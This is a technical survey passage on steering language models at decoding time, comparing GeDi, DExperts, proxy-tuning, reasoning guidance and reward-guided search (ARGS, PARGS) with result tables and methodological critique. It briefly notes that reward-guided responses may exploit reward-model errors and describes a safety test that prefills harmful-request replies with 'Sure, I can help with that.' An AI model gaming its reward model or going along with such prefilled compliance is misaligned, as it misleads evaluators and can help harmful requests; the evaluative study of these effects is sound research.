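In the main sentiment experiment, a guide trained on film reviews steered GPT2-XL as it continued the openings of 50 book chapters. People rated how positive each text was and how much it resembled a book, both from 1 to 5, and noted whether it read like a film review. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the positive steering result first and the negative steering result second.

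| Method | Positivity | Resembles a book | Reads like a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL without guidance | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% |
| PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% |
| GeDi, mixed losses | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% |
| GeDi, generative loss only | 3.85 / 1.85 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% |
| The guide writing alone, mixed losses | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% |

The same small model wrote mostly film reviews by itself, but when it only guided GPT2-XL, the larger model's book style stayed almost intact. This is the best evidence that the comparison transfers the sentiment and cancels much of the subject matter. The cancellation was incomplete, since negative steering with the purely generative guide still produced film reviews 16% of the time. Each setting had only 50 texts, so the small differences between GeDi and PPLM in positive steering are uncertain.

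People rated the toxicity of 100 texts per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT2-XL scored 1.45 without guidance and 1.17 with GeDi, while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. The purely generative guide scored 1.13 for toxicity and 3.25 for quality, so the classification loss didn't improve detoxification in this test, although it may have helped quality. All these texts used greedy decoding, which matters for the later comparison with DExperts.

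### DExperts: adding a difference of logits

DExperts uses two separate language models. The expert learns from text with the desired attribute and the anti-expert from text with the unwanted one. At each step, the method adds the difference between their logits, multiplied by a guidance weight α, to the base model's logits:

z = z_base + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token by a ratio:

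q(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) · [P⁺(v | prefix) / P⁻(v | prefix)]^α

The table for "It was a" also works for DExperts if we treat the positive predictions as the expert's and the negative ones as the anti-expert's. The expert-to-anti-expert ratios are 6 for "great", 0.14 for "dull" and 1.08 for "film". With α = 1, the guided probabilities are 0.67, 0.02 and 0.30. With the same inputs and a weight of 1, GeDi gave 0.37, 0.08 and 0.55.

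The gap arises because GeDi multiplies by a probability, which cannot exceed 1, while DExperts multiplies by a ratio, which has no upper limit. If R is the ratio for a token and the prefix is neutral, GeDi multiplies the token's probability by R / (1 + R). A ratio of 6 becomes 0.857, and a ratio of 600 becomes 0.998. For small ratios the two multipliers are nearly the same, so GeDi can suppress a word about as strongly as DExperts, but it can't promote one nearly as much. In the example, DExperts raises "great" relative to "film" by a factor of 5.5, and GeDi raises it by a factor of 1.65.

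Earlier text also changes how GeDi behaves. If the text so far were 99 times as likely under the negative label, all of GeDi's class probabilities would be small, and without length normalisation it would give 0.66, 0.03 and 0.31, almost the same as DExperts. Unnormalised GeDi therefore corrects a negative text strongly and leaves a clearly positive one alone. DExperts applies the same multipliers to both texts, as long as each small model's next-token probabilities are the same in both cases.

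Before adding the difference, DExperts keeps only the tokens in the base model's nucleus, the set that nucleus sampling would keep. Small language models fine-tuned on narrow data can assign odd ratios to unlikely tokens, and the restriction keeps those tokens out of the text. It can also exclude a useful word. In the example, all three words remain with a threshold of 0.9, but only "film" and "dull" remain with a threshold of 0.8, and no value of α could bring back "great".

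### The reward behind the ratio

Adding the log-ratios over a complete text gives the whole-text reward that DExperts implies:

r(text) = log P⁺(text) − log P⁻(text)

A text scores highly if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. By Bayes' rule, this reward is also the log-odds that the text has the desired attribute, if the expert and anti-expert model the two classes accurately and the classes are equally common. Without length normalisation, GeDi's reward is the logarithm of the corresponding probability. This logarithm cannot exceed zero, whereas log-odds have no upper limit, so the cap in the example also applies to whole texts.

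This is why DExperts doesn't need a separate classifier. It fine-tunes the two language models with the usual next-token loss, each on its own collection of text, and classifies text by comparing the probabilities they assign.

The log-ratio for a single token is also more than a judgement of that token. Averaging the exponentiated reward over everything the anti-expert might write next gives

Σ P⁻(completion | prefix) · P⁺(text) / P⁻(text) = P⁺(prefix) / P⁻(prefix)

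The logarithm of the right-hand side is the soft value for a guidance weight of 1, and the log-ratio at each token is the change in that value. The log-ratios are therefore exact guidance for the anti-expert, and adding them to it would turn it into the expert. DExperts adds them to a third model, where they only approximate the right guidance because that model may continue a prefix differently than the anti-expert would.

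A ratio also hides how likely a token is under the expert. *CoGate* (2026), which proposes a method for generating secure code, criticises purely relative decoding signals for this reason. For example, expert and anti-expert probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 give a ratio of 6, and so do 0.00006 and 0.00001. DExperts raises the logit equally in both cases, although the expert assigns the second token a probability near zero. Restricting the candidates to the nucleus helps only if the base model also assigns that token a low probability.

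### The head-to-head test on toxicity

Liu and colleagues trained the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had. They tried three sizes of GPT-2 for these two models, used GPT-2 Large as the base model, and set α to 2. In the example, doubling α from 1 to 2 would raise the probability of "great" from 0.67 to 0.92.

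The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, or 1,000 for the much slower PPLM.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| The non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
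| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

On its own, the expert produced text that was hardly less toxic than GPT-2's, but contrasting it with the anti-expert reduced toxicity substantially. Larger guides made the text more fluent but didn't reduce toxicity further. DExperts still outperformed GeDi when Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs.

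The perplexities are less convincing as evidence against GeDi. Krause and colleagues chose its exponent, filter and repetition penalty for greedy decoding, but Liu and colleagues kept those settings while sampling at random. They also list GeDi's general filtering threshold of 0.8, not the 0.97 that Krause and colleagues used for detoxification. For DExperts, they chose α after examining the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. The guides were also trained on different collections of comments. The table therefore compares two complete systems, and the gap doesn't show how much the ratio contributed.

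Human ratings supported the ranking but suggested a smaller effect. Three people judged each of 960 pairs of continuations, drawn from 120 prompts. In comparisons with each of four other methods, they more often rated DExperts the less toxic, but its lead over unguided GPT-2 was only about 10 percentage points. Many of the pairs probably contained no toxic text, whereas average maximum toxicity uses only the most toxic of 25 continuations. Raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, despite its higher perplexity.

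### What the expert contributes

The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model as its own expert, which changes the formula to

z = (1 + α) · z_base − α · z⁻

The anti-expert-only version needs no examples of desirable text. It still did slightly better than GeDi in the toxicity test, but its text became less fluent and more repetitive. The film-review example suggests why. With α = 1, the probabilities of "great", "dull" and "film" become 0.54, 0.17 and 0.28. The word "film" is neutral, but its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.28 because the anti-expert gives it a higher probability than the base model does. An expert trained on the same kind of text would cancel this effect.

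Sentiment shows the difference more clearly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned experts on between 4,000 and 5,000 film reviews for each sentiment and steered GPT-2 Large toward positive continuations. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94% with DExperts, compared with 86% for GeDi and 61% for the version with only an anti-expert. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the full method produced positive text 36% of the time and GeDi 27%. The anti-expert alone did so only 4% of the time, so avoiding negative words is evidently not enough to make text positive.

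The evaluation classifier was trained on the same set of reviews as the DExperts models, which may have favoured them. GeDi's guide was trained on a different set of film reviews, but retraining it on the shared set made its results slightly worse, so the difference in training data doesn't explain why GeDi did worse than DExperts. The positive expert used alone beat both methods on the difficult prompts, scoring 44%, but its perplexity was 64 because it steered almost everything towards films.

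DExperts also needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments and an equal amount of non-toxic text, it reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level after about three minutes of fine-tuning. More data continued to improve the results, but a developer could build an anti-expert for an unusual definition of harmful language without a large labelled dataset.

The final toxicity test used GPT-3 Ada, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so the guides could rescore only those. Average maximum toxicity still fell from 0.525 to 0.293, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%. The guides were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, so they didn't have to be copies of the model they steered.

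### The same methods on newer base models

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared GeDi and DExperts with its own, much simpler guide, SWAI, on Meta's Llama 3 models. SWAI uses a table that scores each token by how often it occurs in text with and without the attribute. At each step, it looks up the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. A token's score doesn't depend on the prefix, so the table can't forecast how the text will continue.

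With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o judged how often the output had the intended one of three reading levels or three levels of politeness.

| Method | Correct reading level | Correct politeness | Perplexity in the politeness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37% | 57% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39% | 22% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35% | 69% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 85% | 77% | 25.9 |

DExperts worked fairly well for politeness and produced the most fluent text in that test, but neither older method controlled reading level. On a toxicity test in which some of the targets were toxic, DExperts and SWAI had similar accuracy (77% and 78%), but DExperts had the higher F1 score (0.585 against 0.552).

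These results suggest that a language model is not necessarily a better guide than a word list. Reading level and politeness depend heavily on individual words, which suits a fixed list. But the comparison has weaknesses. All the reading-level and politeness accuracies for GeDi and DExperts are multiples of 1/77, which suggests that An and colleagues tested them on only 77 texts each. The reported chance-corrected agreement between DExperts' intended and judged reading levels was exactly zero. That happens when all the targets or all the judgements fall into a single class, so the 35% accuracy may reflect the test setup more than the method's ability.

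### Carrying fine-tuning over to a larger model

If the expert is a fine-tuned model and the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning, the difference between their logits represents what fine-tuning changed. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used this difference to guide large models with small ones. They subtracted the logits of Meta's Llama 2 7B from those of its chat version and added the result to the logits of the untuned 70B model, with α = 1. Their method, proxy-tuning, uses the DExperts formula, but the attribute is everything chat training changed.

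| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (AlpacaFarm), win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K), correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

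Liu and colleagues calculate that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's 70B chat model. The results ranged from 53% on arithmetic to 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closed about 76% of the gap. Most of the improvement was therefore available from the small model, and the larger base model added a modest amount on every test that left room for improvement.

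Rearranging the formula helps explain when the large model contributes:

z_large + (z_tuned − z_small) = z_tuned + (z_large − z_small)

The right-hand side starts with the tuned small model and adds what the large base model has learned beyond the small one. This includes more factual knowledge for general instructions, but it helped little with programming. Given ten attempts at each problem, a 7B model specialised in code solved 68.9% of one benchmark. Proxy-tuning solved 65.7% with the 13B base model and 70.7% with the 70B one, while the directly tuned 70B model solved 89.2%.

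Unlike DExperts, proxy-tuning doesn't first cut the vocabulary to the base model's nucleus, so it can promote tokens that the base model would almost never choose. When the small model was fine-tuned on arithmetic solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs, the large models it guided used this format in more than 99.7% of their answers. DExperts' truncation would make this difficult, because the hash signs are unlikely to be in the base model's nucleus.

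In all these methods, the guide and the base model must use the same tokens or have some way to translate between them. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text. In its experiments, a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently beat both the untuned model and the small tuned expert.

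### Reasoning as the attribute

Reasoning is a harder test than style because the guide has to influence decisions over thousands of tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) guided Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B using the difference between the logits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of reasoning and those of the model it started from. Their method, ThinkLogit, raised the large model's average accuracy on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks from 35.0% to 42.5%, compared with 33.1% for the small reasoning model alone.

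A 32B model fully trained on the same kind of reasoning averaged 60.2%, so guidance recovered about 30% of the improvement. The gain over the guide also varied. On the AIME 2025 competition, ThinkLogit solved 19.2% of the problems and the guide alone solved 18.8%. In the failures Zhang and colleagues examined, the guided model's output sometimes described contradictions that did not exist or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

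They improved the guide by training it with DPO on pairs in which one model had solved a problem and the other had failed. Some pairs trained it to correct the large model's mistakes, and others trained it to leave the large model's correct answers unchanged. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, training on both kinds raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.7%. Using only the first kind lowered it to 57.2%, and using only the second lowered it to 51.9%. The training problems were all mathematical, and the new guide did slightly worse than the original on programming.

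ThinkLogit also worked across model families after the researchers matched each token to the one with the closest spelling in the other model's vocabulary. The Qwen-based guide raised the accuracy of LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B on a set of math problems by 25.9 percentage points.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, removed the need for fine-tuning. Their expert and anti-expert are the same small model under two different instructions, one to go straight to the answer and one to double-check every step. The difference steers a large reasoning model towards shorter reasoning:

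z = z_base + α · (z_brief − z_verbose)

Guiding Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B at α = 5 shortened the reasoning by 31% across seven benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which Luo and Chen treat as unchanged. As in DExperts, the guide could rescore only tokens in the large model's nucleus. The large model also kept its own logit for ending the reasoning, so the small model could make further checking less likely but could not directly end the reasoning.

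The two instructions led to similar predictions while the large model was still working towards an answer. After the correct answer appeared, the predictions diverged about seven times as much, because the brief instruction made an ending more likely and the verbose one made another check more likely. Guidance therefore lowered the probability of words such as "But" mainly after the answer. Banning such words everywhere lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 14 percentage points, while DoubtLess did not lower it.

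In a control experiment, Luo and Chen tested whether the choice of tokens mattered. They kept the sizes of the logit changes but assigned them to random tokens in the nucleus, and the reasoning length changed by only 1%. With a weight of −5, the reasoning on AIME 2025 became 26% longer.

Larger guides were not better at the same weight. On AIME 2025, guides with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters cut the reasoning by close to 60%, but accuracy fell, as it did with the smallest guide at α = 10. Larger models' logits appear to differ more between the two instructions, so a weight chosen for one guide can be too strong for another.

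## Whole-text reward models used on unfinished text: ARGS

FUDGE, RAD, controlled decoding and DExperts all need a guide trained specially for decoding. Many developers already have an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons between complete responses. *ARGS: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used such a model unchanged, scoring each prefix as if it were a complete response.

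### One decoding step

At each step, ARGS takes the base model's k most likely tokens, appends each one separately to the prefix and runs the reward model on the k resulting texts. Each candidate v then gets the score

s(v) = z_v + w · r(prefix + v)

where z_v is the token's logit, r is the reward and w is the guidance weight. ARGS-greedy picks the candidate with the highest score, and ARGS-stochastic samples one at a chosen temperature.

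RAD uses the same formula, but its guide was trained on prefixes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) treats the formula as the general form of token-level reward guidance and says methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the reward term.

Only the differences between the candidates' rewards matter. Suppose the reward model gives the example sentence 3.0 if it ends in "saint", 2.8 if it ends in "legend" and −1.0 if it ends in "idiot". With w = 1.5, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of 6.5, 5.2 and −1.5. A constant added to all three rewards would cancel out, so a reward model can score a prefix far too high or too low without harm, as long as it makes the same error for every candidate.

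That works for the last word, because every candidate completes the sentence. One word earlier, the model can end the sentence after "patiently" or continue with "you". The reward model might give the finished sentence 3.0 and the one that stops at "you" only 0.5, because an incomplete sentence is a poor response. If the base model considers the two options equally likely, ARGS-stochastic at a temperature of 1 lowers the probability of "you" from 50% to about 2%. But the completed sentences that continue with "you" average a reward of about 2.6. A guide that predicted this average would lower the probability only to 35%.

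### Gains on LLaMA and OPT

Khanov and colleagues mainly tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. Their base model was Meta's LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The reward model started from this model and predicted 74.58% of the choices in held-out comparisons. They set w to 1.5 and k to 10, which gave the highest average reward on validation data. GPT-4 also scored pairs of responses to 300 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

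| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity | ARGS-greedy wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 54.33% |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.813 | 55.33% |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.56 | 0.772 | |

Khanov and colleagues report a 19.56% increase in average reward over greedy decoding. The percentage means little, because rewards have no natural zero. If the reward model gave every text 5 points more, the same 1.14-point gain would be a 10.6% increase.

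The same reward model guided the text and scored the results, so a higher average reward shows that ARGS found responses this model scores highly, which could include responses that exploit its errors. If every response had gained 1.14 points, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people prefer the ARGS response 76% of the time. GPT-4, which was not used for guidance, rated the ARGS response better or tied in 64% of cases.

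Counting ties as successes inflates even that figure. If two methods were equally good and GPT-4 gave them the same score on 20% of prompts, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Against greedy decoding, ARGS lost on about 36% of prompts, so it won more often than it lost unless more than 29% were ties. Against top-k sampling, it lost on about 46%, so ties on 9% of prompts would mean that it lost more often than it won. Even with no ties, a 54.33% win rate on 300 prompts would be within sampling error of an even result.

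Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline because it tends to produce repetitive text. In response to a question about setting up a Christmas light show, its output repeated a question about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect three times, while the ARGS output suggested equipment and a test run. But ARGS can produce repetitive text too. When a user asked about winter gloves, its output recommended leather ones and then had seven sentences in a row that began with "They are also". A reward model that scores only the text so far may well give a high score to each added compliment.

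Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses raised the average reward more than ARGS did. Fine-tuning raised it from 3.98 to 5.73 under greedy decoding, while ARGS raised the original model's reward only to 5.03. The two gains mostly added together when the methods were combined, so ARGS was still useful after fine-tuning.

A second experiment compared ARGS with PPO and DPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using Meta's OPT-1.3b as the base model and OPT-350m as the reward model. The average reward was 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. The comparison with PPO is reasonably fair because PPO had trained against the same reward model. DPO never uses the reward model, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure. DPO's diversity score was also only 0.096, against 0.322 for ARGS, which suggests very repetitive text and perhaps a poorly tuned baseline. GPT-4 rated ARGS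 at least as good as PPO on 72.33% of prompts.

The OPT experiments include one partial check on the circular measurement. ARGS still beat greedy decoding when the smaller OPT-125m guided the text and OPT-350m measured the reward. But the two reward models were trained on the same dataset, so they probably share some errors.

### Prefix scores that training leaves open

Rashid and colleagues object that nothing in the training of an ordinary reward model determines its scores for prefixes. The loss for a pair of responses is

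−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and both responses are complete. Scores for prefixes never appear in this loss, so changing them would leave it the same. Their Theorem 1 states that a model trained this way may give a prefix any score at all. The proof treats the reward of a text as the sum of contributions from its tokens. Training fixes the total for each complete text, and infinitely many sets of contributions add up to the same total.

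In their extreme case, every prefix scores zero, so nothing guides the text until the last token. If texts can vary in length, this is worse than no guidance. The token that ends the text is often among the candidates, and ARGS would compare the reward for stopping with a score of zero for every other candidate. With w = 1.5 and a reward of 3 for the text so far, the end token would become 90 times as likely relative to the others, and the response would end at the first acceptable point. With a reward of −3, the response would hardly ever end. The reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary, would determine which of these happens.

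### How trained reward models score half a response

The theorem establishes what training permits, but real reward models are more constrained. The same network weights score both short and long texts, and a complete short answer may closely resemble the beginning of a longer one. What the network learns about complete texts should therefore partly carry over to prefixes.

The ARGS results support this. Using prefix scores to choose tokens raised the reward of the finished responses by more than a point, which would not have happened if those scores were arbitrary. Because the same model guided the text and measured the reward, the experiment provides little evidence about quality, but it does test whether prefix scores are related to final scores.

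Other measurements suggest that the relation can be weak. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models from seven base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The reward models picked the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs when given complete responses, but in only 48% to 60% when given the first half of each response, where chance is 50%.

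The first halves contained much more information than this suggests. Nikulkov also trained versions with two extra loss terms, one that pulls each prefix score towards the final score and one that pulls it towards the score at the next token. With these terms, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9% on first halves and stayed the same on complete responses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 51.1% to 84.7% on first halves.

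ARGS might still work despite the near-chance accuracy halfway through, because Nikulkov compared the first halves of two different responses, whereas ARGS compares texts that differ only in their last token. An error that affects the whole prefix cancels in ARGS's comparison but not in Nikulkov's. Noise that depends on the latest token remains, and there seems to have been a lot of it. The ordinary Llama reward model's score typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next, compared with about 0.25 for the version with the extra terms.

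*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low accuracy on HH-RLHF. Ordinary reward models scored the beginning of the preferred response higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. But the first few words of a response often reveal little about its quality, so even the best possible predictor would often be wrong. After training on prefixes, the paper's largest model reached only 64.7% at 50 tokens.

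*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. It compared partial and final rewards on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. However, these correlations appear to pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts lead to higher rewards whatever the response. A reward model could therefore achieve a high correlation without being able to rank candidates for the same prefix, which is all ARGS needs it to do.

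Rashid and colleagues also asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 50% of pairs when the summaries stopped a quarter of the way through, 43% at halfway, 50% at three quarters, and 80% when the summaries were complete. There were only about ten pairs at each length, so these figures are very imprecise.

The evidence shows that ordinary reward models have some information about prefixes, but the amount depends on the model and the prefix's length. A developer can't infer this amount from the model's accuracy on complete responses.

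### Training on pairs of prefixes

To repair the problem, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes with the same pairwise loss. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length i and assume that the beginning of the preferred response is also preferred:

L_i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected))

If one response is shorter, PARGS pads it to the length of the other. It trains on a random selection of prefixes because using all of them would take too much compute. It then decodes with the ARGS formula, usually sampling from the candidates instead of always taking the best one.

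The assumption is false for many individual pairs. Two responses may begin with the same sentence, and a bad response may begin well. As with FUDGE, the conflicting labels are supposed to turn the score into a forecast. Lemma 2 states that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the scores satisfy

σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = P(text 1 is preferred to text 2 | prefix 1, prefix 2)

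The difference between two prefix scores is then the log-odds that text continued from the first prefix is preferred to text continued from the second.

The lemma needs a further assumption, because there may be no single set of scores that fits all the probabilities. Suppose that people's choices between complete texts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Texts that begin with prefix A always have a reward of 0, those that begin with B always have 2, and those that begin with C have 4 or −4 with equal probability. B then beats A 88% of the time, and C beats A 50% of the time. To fit these results, A and C must have the same score and B must score 2 points higher. Those scores imply that C beats B 12% of the time, but the true figure is 44%. A more flexible network can't remove this conflict, because the loss uses only one score per prefix, so training would produce a compromise between the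 conflicting scores.

The lemma also covers prefixes of different lengths, but the loss compares only prefixes of equal length. Adding 5 to the score of every 20-token prefix would not change the loss, so training can't determine how a 20-token prefix should score relative to a 21-token one. This doesn't affect decoding, because all the candidates at one step produce prefixes of the same length, and a constant that depends only on length changes their scores equally.

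Even scores that fit the lemma perfectly don't give the exact rule. In the earlier example, texts that begin with token A always earn 0.6, and those that begin with B earn 1 or 0 with equal probability. A text that begins with A would beat one that begins with B about 52% of the time, so A would score 0.09 higher, close to the 0.1 difference in average reward. With a guidance weight of 4, A's probability would be 59%, whereas the exact rule gives it 28%. PARGS would therefore favour the safe token, much as the average-reward rule does.

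The probabilities in the lemma also refer to continuations in the preference data, which may differ from the base model's. Rashid and colleagues consider this an advantage because, unlike in controlled decoding, the guide doesn't need retraining for each new base model.

### A ratio of two policies

Theorem 3 relates PARGS to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each length i, let q_i be the distribution that best balances reward against KL divergence if texts of i tokens count as complete:

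q_i(text) ∝ p(text) · exp(w · r(text))

The theorem states that PARGS chooses the next token with probability

π(v | prefix) ∝ q_i(prefix + v) / q_{i−1}(prefix)

The exact rule is also a ratio of two prefix probabilities, but both come from a single distribution over complete texts. Here the numerator and the denominator come from different distributions, one optimal for texts of i tokens and the other for texts of i − 1. The guided model therefore doesn't follow any single fine-tuned policy. Rashid and colleagues present this as a necessary tradeoff for avoiding both arbitrary prefix scores and a sum over every possible completion.

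The proof depends only on the decoding formula, not on how the reward model was trained, so the theorem also holds for ARGS, and even for a reward model with random prefix scores. The theorem describes only the form of the guidance, so any claim that PARGS guides better has to rest on the training and the experiments.

### PARGS against ARGS and fine-tuning

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on summaries of Reddit posts with GPT-2 Large, on HH-RLHF dialogue with Llama 2 7B, and on UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions, with Zephyr-7B. They scored 100 samples per task with a separate reward model trained on complete texts.

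| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where it also matched PPO. Its improvement over ARGS was only just significant on UltraFeedback (p = 0.04) and was not significant on HH-RLHF (p = 0.46), the dataset used for the main ARGS experiment. Best-of-10 did much better than every guided method on both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

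GPT-4's judgments were similar, and this time wins and ties are listed separately. PARGS won 73% of the comparisons with ARGS on summaries and lost the rest. On HH-RLHF it won 49%, tied 11% and lost 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Against DPO on the same task, it won 27% and lost 59%.

The comparison with controlled decoding covers only part of that method. Rashid and colleagues used the CD-FUDGE guide, which Mudgal and colleagues had found much better at improving helpfulness when it chose whole blocks of text than when it adjusted single tokens. DPO may have been a weak baseline on UltraFeedback, since it scored below ordinary sampling.

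When the training set had as many prefixes as complete examples, the average reward for summaries was 1.64, barely above the 1.57 for ARGS. With one and a half times as many prefixes, it rose to 2.32, and adding more made little difference.

Xie and colleagues tried the same equal-length training and got the opposite result. They used ARGS to guide Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of the unguided model. With an ordinary reward model, the guided responses won or tied 56.33% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 52.67% for Llama-3-8B. After plain training on prefix pairs, the rates fell to 46.00% and 47.67%. The responses also became less varied, and one recipe for scrambled eggs ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

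They attribute the failure to the assumption that every prefix of a preferred response is preferable. Their method discards a pair of prefixes if a larger reward model ranks them differently from the label, and gives more weight to pairs on which the larger model is confident. This raised the rates to 57.00% and 55.33%, only slightly above those of the ordinary reward model. The two groups used different base models and reward models, so it is unclear why the same training helped in one case and hurt in the other.

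ARGS did worst on arithmetic. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 54.0% to 45.5% and of a 3-billion-parameter model from 61.5% to 55.0%. The filtered prefix training raised accuracy to 52.5% and 61.0%, still below the base models. A beam search that used the same guide to choose single tokens beat the base models, reaching 57.0% and 66.0%.

### ARGS as a baseline in 2026

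Researchers still use ARGS, usually as a baseline. *LLMdoctor* (2026) ran it on HH-RLHF with the original settings of w = 1.5 and k = 10. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) built a variant that adjusts the reward before ARGS adds it to the logits.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. Lin and Zhang used ARGS-greedy with newer reward models and tuned its settings for each task. In the safety test, each response to a harmful request began with "Sure, I can help with that." Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness on HH-RLHF. The last two tests use multiple-choice questions.

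| Base model | Test | Base model alone | ARGS | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe responses (lower is better) | 54.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge, correct | 84.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro, correct | 44.1% | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsafe responses (lower is better) | 67.8% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
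| Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness | 7.66 | 8.09 | 8.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge, correct | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU-Pro, correct | 39.5% | 37.3% | 44.2% |

These results are better evidence for ARGS than the original ones because a different model or an answer key judged every response. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ARGS nearly matched best-of-64 on both sets of questions, although its reward model had no special training on prefixes. ARGS barely improved helpfulness, the attribute Khanov and colleagues designed it to improve. With the smaller base model and a weaker reward model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell. The original method is also slow because the reward model must process every candidate at every step.

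ARGS can also have no measurable effect. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B corrected grammatical errors, and a reward model scored the corrections. The base model averaged 3.02, ARGS 2.98 and PARGS 2.96, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18. FaRMA, a later method from the group that developed PARGS, averaged 3.53.

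## Reward models that score every next token in one pass

ARGS has to run its reward model separately for every candidate token, but a guide with a language model's output layer can score every possible next token in one pass. GeDi and DExperts work this way, but they learn from texts sorted by attribute. Newer one-pass guides learn from pairwise comparisons, as ordinary reward models do.

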